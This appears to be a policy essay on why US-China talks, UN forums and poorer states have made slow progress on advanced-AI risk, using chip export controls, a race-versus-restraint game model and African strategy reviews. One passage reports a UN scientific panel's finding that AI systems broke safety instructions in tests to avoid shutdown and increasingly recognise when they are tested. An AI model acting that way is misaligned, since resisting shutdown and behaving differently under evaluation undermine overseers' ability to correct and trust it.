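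Much of a negotiator's skill comes from experience with the other side. A trade official who has spent ten years on farm tariffs can usually tell a real refusal from an opening position. The Americans and Chinese who met in Geneva in May 2024 had no earlier round of official AI talks to learn from. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the two sides were still trying to frame an agenda.

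Expert networks save negotiators from arguing over basic facts. In climate diplomacy, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed the science since 1988, and governments approve its summaries line by line. The UN's scientific panel on AI is far younger. AI companies know the most about advanced models, but some experts whom Ebner and colleagues consulted complained that these companies usually send policy staff to diplomatic meetings instead of the engineers who design the systems.

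Informal talks let officials try out an idea before their governments have to defend it. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists could discuss arms control at the Pugwash conferences without committing either state. The Oxford programme offers private round tables for a similar purpose.

When a venue is already settled, governments don't have to agree on where to hold talks before starting them. A state worried about another's nuclear material, for example, can go to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. By contrast, the International Telecommunication Union, the OECD and UNESCO all work on AI governance, often with overlapping mandates. Ebner and colleagues report that this leaves governments and companies unsure which process should guide them. The AI summits also lack a permanent venue.

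Institutional memory makes it harder for a government to forget what it has agreed. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years, and delegates arrive with the record of earlier promises. By contrast, when the Paris statement left out the risk thresholds that ministers had agreed to work on in Seoul, no permanent body had the job of asking what had happened to them.

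This comparison may reverse cause and effect. Governments created much of the machinery of nuclear diplomacy because they already feared nuclear weapons, so the lack of similar machinery for AI could be a result of low priority as well as a cause of it. Fear of nuclear war produced the first specialists, who then kept the subject on the agenda in years when presidents were occupied with other matters.

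### What foreign ministries do about AI

Joe Devanny's *Foreign Ministries and Cyber Power*, which the British defence institute RUSI published in 2023 before the Bletchley summit, argued that foreign ministries needed specialist departments for emerging technology, supported by researchers who could follow developments abroad. Foreign ministries negotiate, report on how other states think, and try to keep other departments' foreign contacts consistent.

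Devanny used cyber diplomacy as a model. Britain's foreign ministry had kept a cyber policy department for more than a decade, and the department had grown significantly. Governments had discussed cyber security internationally for about twenty years. They had agreed on voluntary norms and on the principle that international law applies online, but were still arguing over what those norms meant. If AI follows the same course, trained staff will help, but the results may be modest and slow.

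The US State Department has put a lot of effort into using AI as a tool. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* reports that the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years and expanded its own system, StateChat. In MeriTalk's *State CIO Kelly Fletcher*, the department's chief information officer described an assistant for leave and equipment requests and gave the current version a C. These projects may be sensible, but learning to draft cables with StateChat does not make an officer any better at judging whether another country is testing its models honestly.

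Some outside advice has a similar emphasis. Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, recommended a secure AI system for the whole department and regular training for every officer, with promotion depending partly on skill with AI. He also wanted the department to pursue rules on watermarks for synthetic content, which address a near-term harm, and an international code of conduct, which would require diplomacy about AI itself.

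American diplomats also handle AI as a political subject. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent embassies talking points to counter claims of an American "kill switch" over technology, as The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reports. The government's efforts to control AI companies' models had caused a backlash abroad. In September an official told the bureau that oversees US missions to the UN to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents and positions, according to Boston 25 News' *US diplomats told to say 'super intelligence'*. In both cases, though, diplomats were relaying a message from above, which takes much less expertise than negotiating a commitment.

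The Treasury leads the talks with China. The Korea Times' *US Treasury's Bessent to discuss AI, rare earths with China's He* (2026) reported that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were due to meet He Lifeng in September to discuss AI, rare earths, fentanyl ingredients and an expiring tariff truce. Two months later Bessent, a finance minister, also told CNBC about the presidents' understanding on military AI.

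This arrangement partly supports the idea that AI has no diplomatic forum of its own and has to share time with tariffs. But Bessent and He already had a working relationship, and within days of their September meeting the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, more than the 2024 talks had achieved. A powerful minister with direct access to the other government may matter more than a department of AI specialists.

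### Hearing a warning and believing it

The main objection to this view is that leaders have now heard the warning. In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies addressed the Security Council, and the US government can consult any expert it likes. Boston 25 News reported that Trump still rejected greater oversight of AI development, saying that he didn't want to hinder the industry and that the country needed an edge over China. If well-informed leaders reject greater oversight, more information seems unlikely to help.

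People who favour the first explanation answer that officials can hear a warning without believing it. Warnings from company chiefs invite suspicion, because saying that their product could threaten humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. In 2026, after Anthropic released details of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, ministerial advisers asked advocates whether it was just hype. The news helped advocates to raise the subject of cyberattacks, but the conversation usually did not move on to other risks.

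Bessent seems to worry much more about what criminals could do with AI than about its makers losing control of it. He has called for "guardrails" to keep powerful models away from hostile groups outside government control, but told a House committee that American companies should decide for themselves whether to slow down, according to The Korea Times. He also said they should be liable for what they build.

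Center's account of China is harder to interpret. He told WVIA that the Chinese officials in Geneva were courteous but chose not to take the risks seriously and sought a geopolitical advantage instead. He led the other side's delegation, so his description may not be neutral. Since then, he said, more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously, and China's leaders speak about them more openly. This is roughly how Haas thought epistemic communities work, with specialists changing what officials see as the national interest. But Center also said that China now has several capable models, which gives it confidence. That confidence might have led China to return to talks even without the researchers' influence.

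If every refusal to act counts as proof that a leader hasn't really understood the risks, no evidence could count against the claim that leaders lack understanding. Trump has said AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, so he doesn't think it is hype. He may doubt that it is dangerous, or he may accept some danger to stay ahead of China. Only the doubt would be a failure of understanding, and his speeches don't show which view he holds.

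### What the view predicts

Countries without a leading AI company offer a better test, because they have less to lose from global rules. If a lack of understanding and staff is holding them back, some should begin to propose commitments once their ministers have had repeated briefings and their foreign ministries have hired specialists, even if their economic interests have not changed. If none do, the cause is probably something else, such as more urgent problems at home.

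If this view is right, a government's interest in the risks of advanced AI should drop sharply after an election changes the leadership where only a few appointees understood them, and last longer where a permanent unit works on the subject. After a serious AI incident, governments with trained staff and a draft proposal should be the ones that negotiate an agreement, while others only make public statements.

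This explanation would be hard to defend if governments with good advice and plenty of specialists kept refusing to negotiate, particularly if their officials accepted in private that the risks were severe. The United States comes closest to that description, but its public record doesn't show what its leaders privately believe.

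## The view that the leading states prefer to compete

Some observers think the US government refuses to negotiate limits on advanced AI simply because it doesn't want them. On this view, the leading states have a fair idea of what an agreement would involve and have decided they would rather compete.

The view is mainly about the United States and China, because a treaty without them would leave out most of the companies that build the most capable models. Both governments have explained their positions publicly, and their reasons are worth taking seriously before looking for motives behind them.

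### The American case against global rules

Trump gave the competitive reason most bluntly. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that whoever wins superintelligence is "the group that wins". In the same speech he made light of warnings that AI could "kill us all", though he said the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. If he believes that coming second is worth very little and that the danger is exaggerated, he has good reason to race and to avoid any agreement that might help China catch up.

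Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a more careful argument to the Security Council the next day. News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that he objected to letting talks between governments about AI "drift towards global governance", though not to the talks themselves, and wanted each country to legislate for its own people. He also argued that national institutions were already doing the job. In remarks that MeriTalk quotes, he said the government had worked with leading companies on testing new models, set up clearing houses to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities, and clarified which existing laws cover harmful uses. He said the speed of progress was no reason to pause.

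He had taken the same position in New Delhi in February, when he told the AI Impact Summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would keep people from benefiting from the technology, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The American position had hardly changed by September, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the Security Council in person.

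A wish to stay ahead of China and a distrust of global bodies lead to different policies, although American officials often express them together. Distrust of global bodies is a reason to refuse a UN regulator, but it doesn't rule out a direct deal with Beijing. The US government proposed the incident channel to China in the same week that it rejected global rules. So the wish to stay ahead, unlike Kratsios's argument, can explain why the direct talks with China have left out limits on development.

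Bessent, who runs those talks, told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences on AI, according to The Straits Times. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". He evidently expects to compete and cooperate at the same time, and nothing in his remarks suggests that the risks are a reason to compete less.

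### The Chinese case for the UN

Chinese officials ask for more international governance of AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

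dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that Fu accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. He said they were forming cliques and pressing other countries not to use Chinese technology. He argued that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and he wanted open-source development and scientific progress that all countries could share.

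In these statements, China neither offers to slow its own development nor explicitly refuses to, so they don't show that it has rejected a slowdown in the way that Kratsios rejected a pause. But Fu asked for wider access to the technology and faster progress for countries that lack it, which is hard to combine with a general slowdown.

People who think states mainly pursue their interests will see China's position as no less self-interested than the American one. A country that is behind can gain from rules that bind the leader, and it risks little by supporting them at the UN when the United States is certain to object. A country that is ahead has good reason to praise national sovereignty and "permissionless innovation", a phrase Kratsios used. Both sides may still be sincere, since people can believe what suits them. Some of what Fu asked for, such as emergency response mechanisms, would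 not obviously help China catch up.

### Why chip controls and safety talks run side by side

Most of the competition between the two governments is over chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips so that Chinese companies can't easily get the computing power to develop the most capable models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" over the long term. The government has sometimes loosened them. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, agreed to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, as announced in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported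 to China* (2026).

American controls on chip sales to China had a gap, because Chinese companies could apparently rent time abroad on chips they couldn't lawfully buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers as the controls tightened. Many of the new data centres there sold computing power to China.

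The rule of November 2026 closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the National Law Review. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

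BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, was therefore writing new restrictions on China's access to AI chips while preparing a dialogue with China on AI risks. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's aim as undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The US government therefore accepts that a state may limit who trains advanced AI, but rejects limits on its own companies. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that the leading states prefer to compete.

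China responded angrily but remained open to talks. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked for consultation, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Two days later, by China's account, Xi and Trump promised closer cooperation on AI.

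A government can consistently try to weaken a rival's AI industry and discuss AI safety with it in the same week, if the safety talks require little of either side. An incident channel doesn't slow any American company or require China to give up chips. Each government can reduce a danger to both while still trying to win. They bargain over chips separately, with other things to trade. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, and a wider trade truce on 10 January.

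The arrangement becomes much harder to keep up once negotiators ask for more. If American negotiators proposed a joint limit on training very large models, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect another attempt to keep China in second place, since the United States already uses chip controls for that purpose. They might also hesitate to describe how China tests its largest models, because the details could reveal which chips it has and where it got them. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* makes a milder version of this point, that the dispute over hardware might affect the first safety dialogue.

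However, the timing of the rule may have had more to do with politics in Washington than with strategy. The Chinese government had been expecting tougher controls since Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of such controls, resigned as head of Nvidia earlier that month. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that divisions within the administration were driving the latest controls, and that China should negotiate with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. If she is right, the American preference for competition is the view of the faction that currently prevails, and it could change if another faction gains influence.

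### A worked example

A small model helps show when competing is sensible for a state. The example is invented, and its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not to estimate any real risk.

Two states each decide whether to race or to restrain their AI development. If both restrain, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains an advantage *A* and the other loses *A*. If both race, the advantages cancel out. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and each state loses *L* in an accident, whoever caused it. The probability of an accident is *q* if one state races and *p*, which is higher, if both do, so each state's expected loss from an accident is *qL* or *pL* respectively.

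Let *A* be 10 and *L* be 100, and suppose at first that the risks are fairly low, with *q* at 0.04 and *p* at 0.08. If only one state races, it gets 10 − 4 = 6, and the state that held back gets −10 − 4 = −14. If both race, each gets −8. The table shows the results for one state because the payoffs are symmetric.

| Low risk | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 0 | −14 |
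| State races | 6 | −8 |

Each state does better by racing, whether its rival restrains itself (6 against 0) or races (−8 against −14). Both therefore race and end up at −8, although both would have preferred mutual restraint, which gives each of them 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Telling the states that restraint would be better for both wouldn't help, because they already know that.

Now suppose that the risks are higher, with *q* at 0.15 and *p* at 0.20.

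| High risk | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 0 | −25 |
| State races | −5 | −20 |

If its rival restrains, a state now does better to restrain too, because winning the race isn't worth a 15 per cent chance of disaster. But if the rival races, racing is still better than being left behind and facing most of the danger anyway. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state would want to change course alone. With these numbers, a state should restrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Game theorists call this situation an assurance problem. Diplomacy can help a lot, because a government that receives a credible promise of restraint has no reason to cheat.

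Comparing the two rows gives the general conditions. If the rival restrains, racing is the better choice when *A* is greater than *qL*, meaning that the prize outweighs the danger of racing alone. If the rival races, racing is still better when *A* is greater than (*p* − *q*)*L*, the danger that a second racer adds.

| | *A* greater than (*p* − *q*)*L* | *A* less than (*p* − *q*)*L* |
|---|---|---|
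| *A* greater than *qL* | Both race | One races, the other restrains |
| *A* less than *qL* | Both restrain or both race, depending on assurance | Both restrain |

The top right cell is the case where it is fairly safe for one state to race but very dangerous for both to, for example with *q* at 0.04 and *p* at 0.20. Each state wants to be the one that races, and each has a reason to convince the other that it will never back down.

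Unlike the states in the model, real states can race a little or a lot, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so a government might restrain itself today to avoid retaliation later. That could make cooperation possible even in the low-risk case, unless the first state to win gains a permanent advantage, as Trump seems to think it will. The model also assumes that each state can be sure what the other has done, but verifying this is a serious problem in itself. It also leaves out companies and factions within governments.

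Two of the example's simplifications probably make restraint look easier than it is. First, the two states start out equal, so they give up the same amount by holding back, whereas a freeze today would leave China behind. Second, the example counts getting ahead of the rival as the only benefit of racing, but a government may also want the technology for its own sake, as Trump seemed to when he said he would not "stifle" its growth. If those other benefits added 6 to each state's payoff from racing, the lone racer in the high-risk table would get 1 instead of −5, and both states would again race, whatever the other did.

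### How beliefs change interests

The states have the same preferences in both tables, valuing the prize at 10 and the disaster at minus 100. The second racer also adds about the same amount of danger (4 in one table and 5 in the other). The main difference is the risk when one state races alone. Once a state believes this risk is above 10 per cent, it is better off holding back if its rival does, instead of racing regardless.

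So the view that governments lack understanding is partly compatible with the view that they prefer to compete. A government acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be far from the real one. If Trump's advisers put the danger at 4 per cent and it is really 15, he is pursuing his interest and making a mistake at the same time. Haas made a similar point when he said that experts help officials decide where the national interest lies.

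The model also shows why informing governments may not be enough. Suppose one state believes the high-risk numbers and the other believes the low-risk ones. The unworried state will race whatever the other does. The worried state can predict this, so it will race too, because racing gives it −20 and holding back gives it −25. One unworried government is therefore enough to cause a race, and the worried one will look hypocritical because it calls for restraint while building as fast as it can. China's behaviour would fit this description, although it would fit opportunism just as well.

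What governments learn about advanced AI also matters. An official who hears that it will be extraordinarily powerful may expect more harm from an accident or more benefit from winning. If the prize *A* and the possible loss *L* both double, the comparison between *A* and *qL* is unchanged. Warnings weaken the case for competing only if they persuade officials that a country could lose control of its own systems even while winning. Warnings about what a rival could do with advanced AI strengthen that case.

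Useful safety measures can also encourage states to race. If an incident channel and better emergency planning cut the damage from an accident from 100 to 60 in the high-risk case, the lone racer's expected loss falls to 9. That is less than the prize of 10, so both states now race whatever the other does. They end up at −12, which is better than the −20 they would get by racing without the measures, but worse than if they had both held back, as they might have done otherwise. Incident channels would still help, since the leading states are already racing and would benefit from a smaller accident. But the example suggests that safety agreements that demand little of states won't necessarily lead to limits on development.

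### What should happen if competition is the obstacle

If the leading states mainly want to win, we would expect them to agree to measures that don't affect their relative positions and refuse those that do. The record of 2026 fits this well. The two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel and discussed exchanging testing methods, but no public account mentions limits on training. If this view is right, chip controls will keep tightening or loosening for reasons of trade and rivalry, and neither government will offer to exchange them for safety commitments.

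The slow start of the incident channel fits this view less well. If neither side gives up anything by using the channel, a preference for competition can't explain why it was still not working in mid-November, though a shortage of staff and procedures might. But a government that reports a serious incident may give something up, because it also tells its rival something about what its models can do. Delay over the definition of an incident would suggest that governments have this worry, while delay over telephone lines and staffing would suggest that they lack the means to run the channel.

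This view will face a harder test if the gap between the two countries closes. A state that supports global rules because it is behind should lose interest in them as it catches up, and a leader that is losing its lead should become more interested. The evidence so far is mixed. According to Seth Center, China's leaders have spoken more openly about the risks as the country's models have improved. Simple self-interest wouldn't explain that, unless China had expected to be treated as an equal only once it had something to bargain with.

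The view would be much less plausible if either government accepted a burdensome limit on its own companies while still expecting the other to race. It would be somewhat less plausible if the United States began to negotiate limits after its leaders changed their minds about the danger, with the rivalry as intense as before. In the model's terms, the competition would have been real, but the estimate of *q* would have determined whether the United States negotiated.

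## The view that most states have more pressing concerns

A third explanation for the slow progress is that many governments have ranked the risks of advanced AI below more immediate problems, such as shortages of doctors, teachers and electricity. Most of the UN's 193 member states have no company that could build an advanced AI system, so they aren't competing to build one and have no developers of their own to restrain. Some critics think these governments have ranked the risks correctly. On this view, a minister can accept that a laboratory in California might lose control of its AI systems and still reasonably give priority to the power grid.

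### The development argument

Indonesia's communications minister summed up the argument as "capacity before compliance" at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she asked for computing resources, AI in local languages and voluntary financing. She also said that one set of rules for every country would be neither realistic nor fair.

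Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session on safety, described the gap with figures that appear in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Africa attracted 3 per cent of global investment in data centres in 2024. The world has more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test AI in only a fraction of them, and models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text. Better coverage of those languages would therefore also make AI safer for the people who speak them.

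Poorer countries want AI mainly for public services. The Maldives' minister told the Dialogue that the country's half a million citizens live across a thousand islands, and that the quality of a service should not depend on distance from the capital. If AI can help with that, slowing it down would disadvantage people who had no part in creating the risks.

Some governments also fear that safety rules will entrench the countries and companies that now lead in AI. A company that already tests its models at great expense can easily meet a rule requiring such tests, while a newcomer may not be able to. India has refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, calling it discriminatory because it recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other states to forgo nuclear weapons. In Geneva, Costa Rica's representative warned that the countries and companies with the most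 computing power also have more say over which risks researchers measure and who can certify a system as safe.

Campaigners have proposed a remedy from climate diplomacy. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all countries share a duty but those that contributed most to a problem should carry more of it. Chad's minister similarly asked for cooperation that takes account of each country's means.

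Some safety rules would hold poorer countries back more than others. A limit on only the largest training runs would, for now, restrict a few American and Chinese companies and barely hold back the Maldives. It would matter more to a country that hopes to train such models itself within a few years. A duty to certify every AI product would burden small developers everywhere. The argument that safety rules would hold poorer countries back is therefore weakest against limits on the largest training runs, the kind of rule that people worried about loss of control most often ask for.

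### Who came to Geneva and what they discussed

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue, held on 6–7 July, drew delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, while the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Even the lowest country count is more than three times the number of countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the difference doesn't measure interest, because Britain chose its guests and the UN invites everyone.

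Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) described the country as absent or peripheral. "Peripheral" seems fairer, because it did send a representative.

The United Nations listed four themes for the discussion: opportunities, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The safety theme also covered "interoperability", meaning ways to make different countries' rules and tests work together. The session for government speeches was titled "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all", according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

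The most direct evidence of governments' priorities comes from the consultations before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Since safety was also an option, the governments' choice is hard to explain by unfamiliarity with AI safety. However, "safety" in such a list can just as easily mean protection from deepfakes as from loss of control, and the ranking doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones.

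Governments also don't speak for everyone in their regions. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from a civil society coalition called the Global South Alliance, asked delegates to agree on "red lines" that no AI system may cross. The coalition later joined four others in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which called for a precautionary approach. The report suggested bans or moratoria on mass surveillance with biometric data, and also on AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. These campaigners evidently saw no conflict between asking for a fairer share of the technology and for limits on it.

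Frontier risks did come up in Geneva. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking them, according to another co-chair of the safety session. Germany's minister announced a national institute to evaluate advanced systems and said AI should remain "a tool in human hands". Thailand's minister asked whether countries could embrace AI and stay in control of it, but then said the greatest danger to trust was fragmentation, meaning incompatible standards and rules.

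Little of this reached the conclusions. In UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN's office for digital technologies, the Dialogue's co-chairs named four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist and need sustained investment.
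- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these mentions loss of control, frontier systems or AI-assisted attacks. A list of agreements leaves out whatever delegations dispute, so the omission could reflect disagreement or indifference. Either way, it leaves delegates little to build on when they meet again in New York in May 2027, the only further session the General Assembly has so far authorised.

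### What the scientific panel told the delegates

On the first morning, before the ministers spoke, delegates heard from the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. In its preliminary report (2026), the panel warned that the gap between AI's growing abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. It also reported that AI systems had broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems were getting better at recognising when they were being tested.

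The panel gave the development argument just as much support. It estimated that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models and depend on systems they cannot build or inspect. Three of the eight headings in the panel's main evidence dealt with concentration or inequality between countries, and two dealt with systems outpacing the ability to govern them.

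The panel's co-chairs were blunter than its report. Yoshua Bengio said scientists could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and the journalist Maria Ressa said the risks to "our species" were too high, according to a United Nations press release (2026). But they refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. They also did not tell governments which problem to put first, so a minister could leave Geneva with good scientific support either for worrying about loss of control or for asking for more computers.

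Ministers who spoke on the second day could have heard the warning the day before, and most of those from poorer countries still talked about capacity. This is weak evidence against the idea that they only need to be told about the risks. But ministries often draft such speeches weeks in advance, so the 2027 session will be a better test of whether the panel changed anyone's mind.

### What African governments put in writing

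Speeches at one meeting are limited evidence, but Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined a longer record. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued from 2023 to 2026 by the African Union and ten states (Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Morocco and Uganda). They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. There were too few texts for statistical methods, so they rated each document by judgement rather than by counting words.

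Every strategy put a high emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety | Strategy or framework |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Where governments did discuss safety, they mostly wrote about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found that governments largely left out "structural" risks, which include the concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

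That finding is probably right about loss of control but too strong about the rest. Kenya's strategy, by the study's own account, treats "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as challenges, and both are close to dependence and concentration. In Geneva, Chad's minister complained that very few actors control AI's development. African governments seem willing to discuss who holds power over AI companies, but they say much less about whether those companies can control their systems.

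The sample also leans towards governments that care about AI, since most African states have no AI strategy. Iluobe and Selvan therefore suspect that attention to safety is lower across the continent as a whole. They caution that strategies describe ambitions more than practice. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly well on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

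One common explanation is that safety is a luxury that governments turn to once they have met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but object that disinformation and misuse of surveillance already harm Africans, so not all the risks are distant. They add that large technology companies help to decide which issues governments treat as urgent. Rwanda and Ethiopia are also poorer per head than Egypt, yet Iluobe and Selvan rate their strategies as paying more attention to safety. Poverty therefore doesn't explain the differences between these governments, though it may explain why they want AI so much.

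### People who doubt the danger

Other critics think severe AI risks should be a low priority in rich countries too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work, and they believe people can keep AI under control without drastic measures. They would rather make societies resilient to accidents and attacks than restrict who may have powerful models, because they think such restrictions would concentrate power.

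Slow adoption would give governments time to respond to many harms, but it offers less protection against a system that does damage before its release. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant raised a recent example, the breach of the model-sharing company Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" rather than powerful AI itself, dpa-AFX reports. He meant that attackers could outmatch defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries held far more power than all the others. Hugging Face had used AI to defend itself against an attack, and he wanted others to have the same means through open-source models. He also objected to basing decisions on "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery.

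Delangue's company distributes open models, so his view suits its business. His view also appeals to governments that can't build their own models. Chile's minister had told the Geneva meeting that governance should not be "born out of fear" and should not be in the hands of a few.

The dispute is partly about whether wide access makes the world safer. Open models help if the main danger is that only a few can defend themselves. But openly releasing a model that can help anyone build a biological weapon makes things worse, and nobody can recall the copies. Delangue still asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, which governments worried about loss of control also want.

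### Accidents abroad and rules made elsewhere

People who want poorer countries to take severe risks more seriously point out that a disaster would affect those countries too. A pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone designed with the help of AI would reach countries with weak hospitals, and might do its worst damage there. Iluobe and Selvan argue more generally that structural risks cross borders and that no country can handle them alone.

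A government can agree with all of this and still decline to act. The benefit of working on a risk depends on both the size of the risk and how much the government's own work would reduce it. Chad, for example, can train nurses but can't make an American company test its models more carefully.

This view explains why Chad has no team of AI safety experts better than it explains why ministers rarely ask the leading states for restraint, since asking takes little money or expertise. The Maldives, which emits almost no greenhouse gases, spent decades demanding that large polluters cut theirs, and in 2009 its ministers held a cabinet meeting underwater to make the point. Poverty and lack of influence did not stop it from speaking out about a danger it believed threatened its existence. In Geneva, its minister said relatively little about loss of control of AI, which suggests that the government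 doesn't see AI in the same way, or at least not yet.

Speaking up about AI may also be riskier than speaking up about the climate. Countries that depend on American models have a reason not to annoy the US government, which controls access to them. Participants in the discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise said that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep that access. To that extent, small states may be quiet because of the rivalry between leading states rather than their own priorities.

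Another reply is that states that stay away leave others to write the rules. Costa Rica's representative said that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. Iluobe and Selvan note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, although safety tests designed elsewhere often work poorly in African conditions. They fear that infrastructure, standards and habits formed now will be hard to change later.

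Sceptics of these forums answer that taking part does not guarantee influence. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concedes that the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. A delegation without technical staff may end up endorsing rules that others drafted, which is a good reason to want capacity first. But training experts takes years, and the rules may be settled before then. Costa Rica proposed a less demanding start before the 2027 session, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Small states could take part in that without a supercomputer, and they would probably have more influence as a group.

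### Votes, attendance and texts

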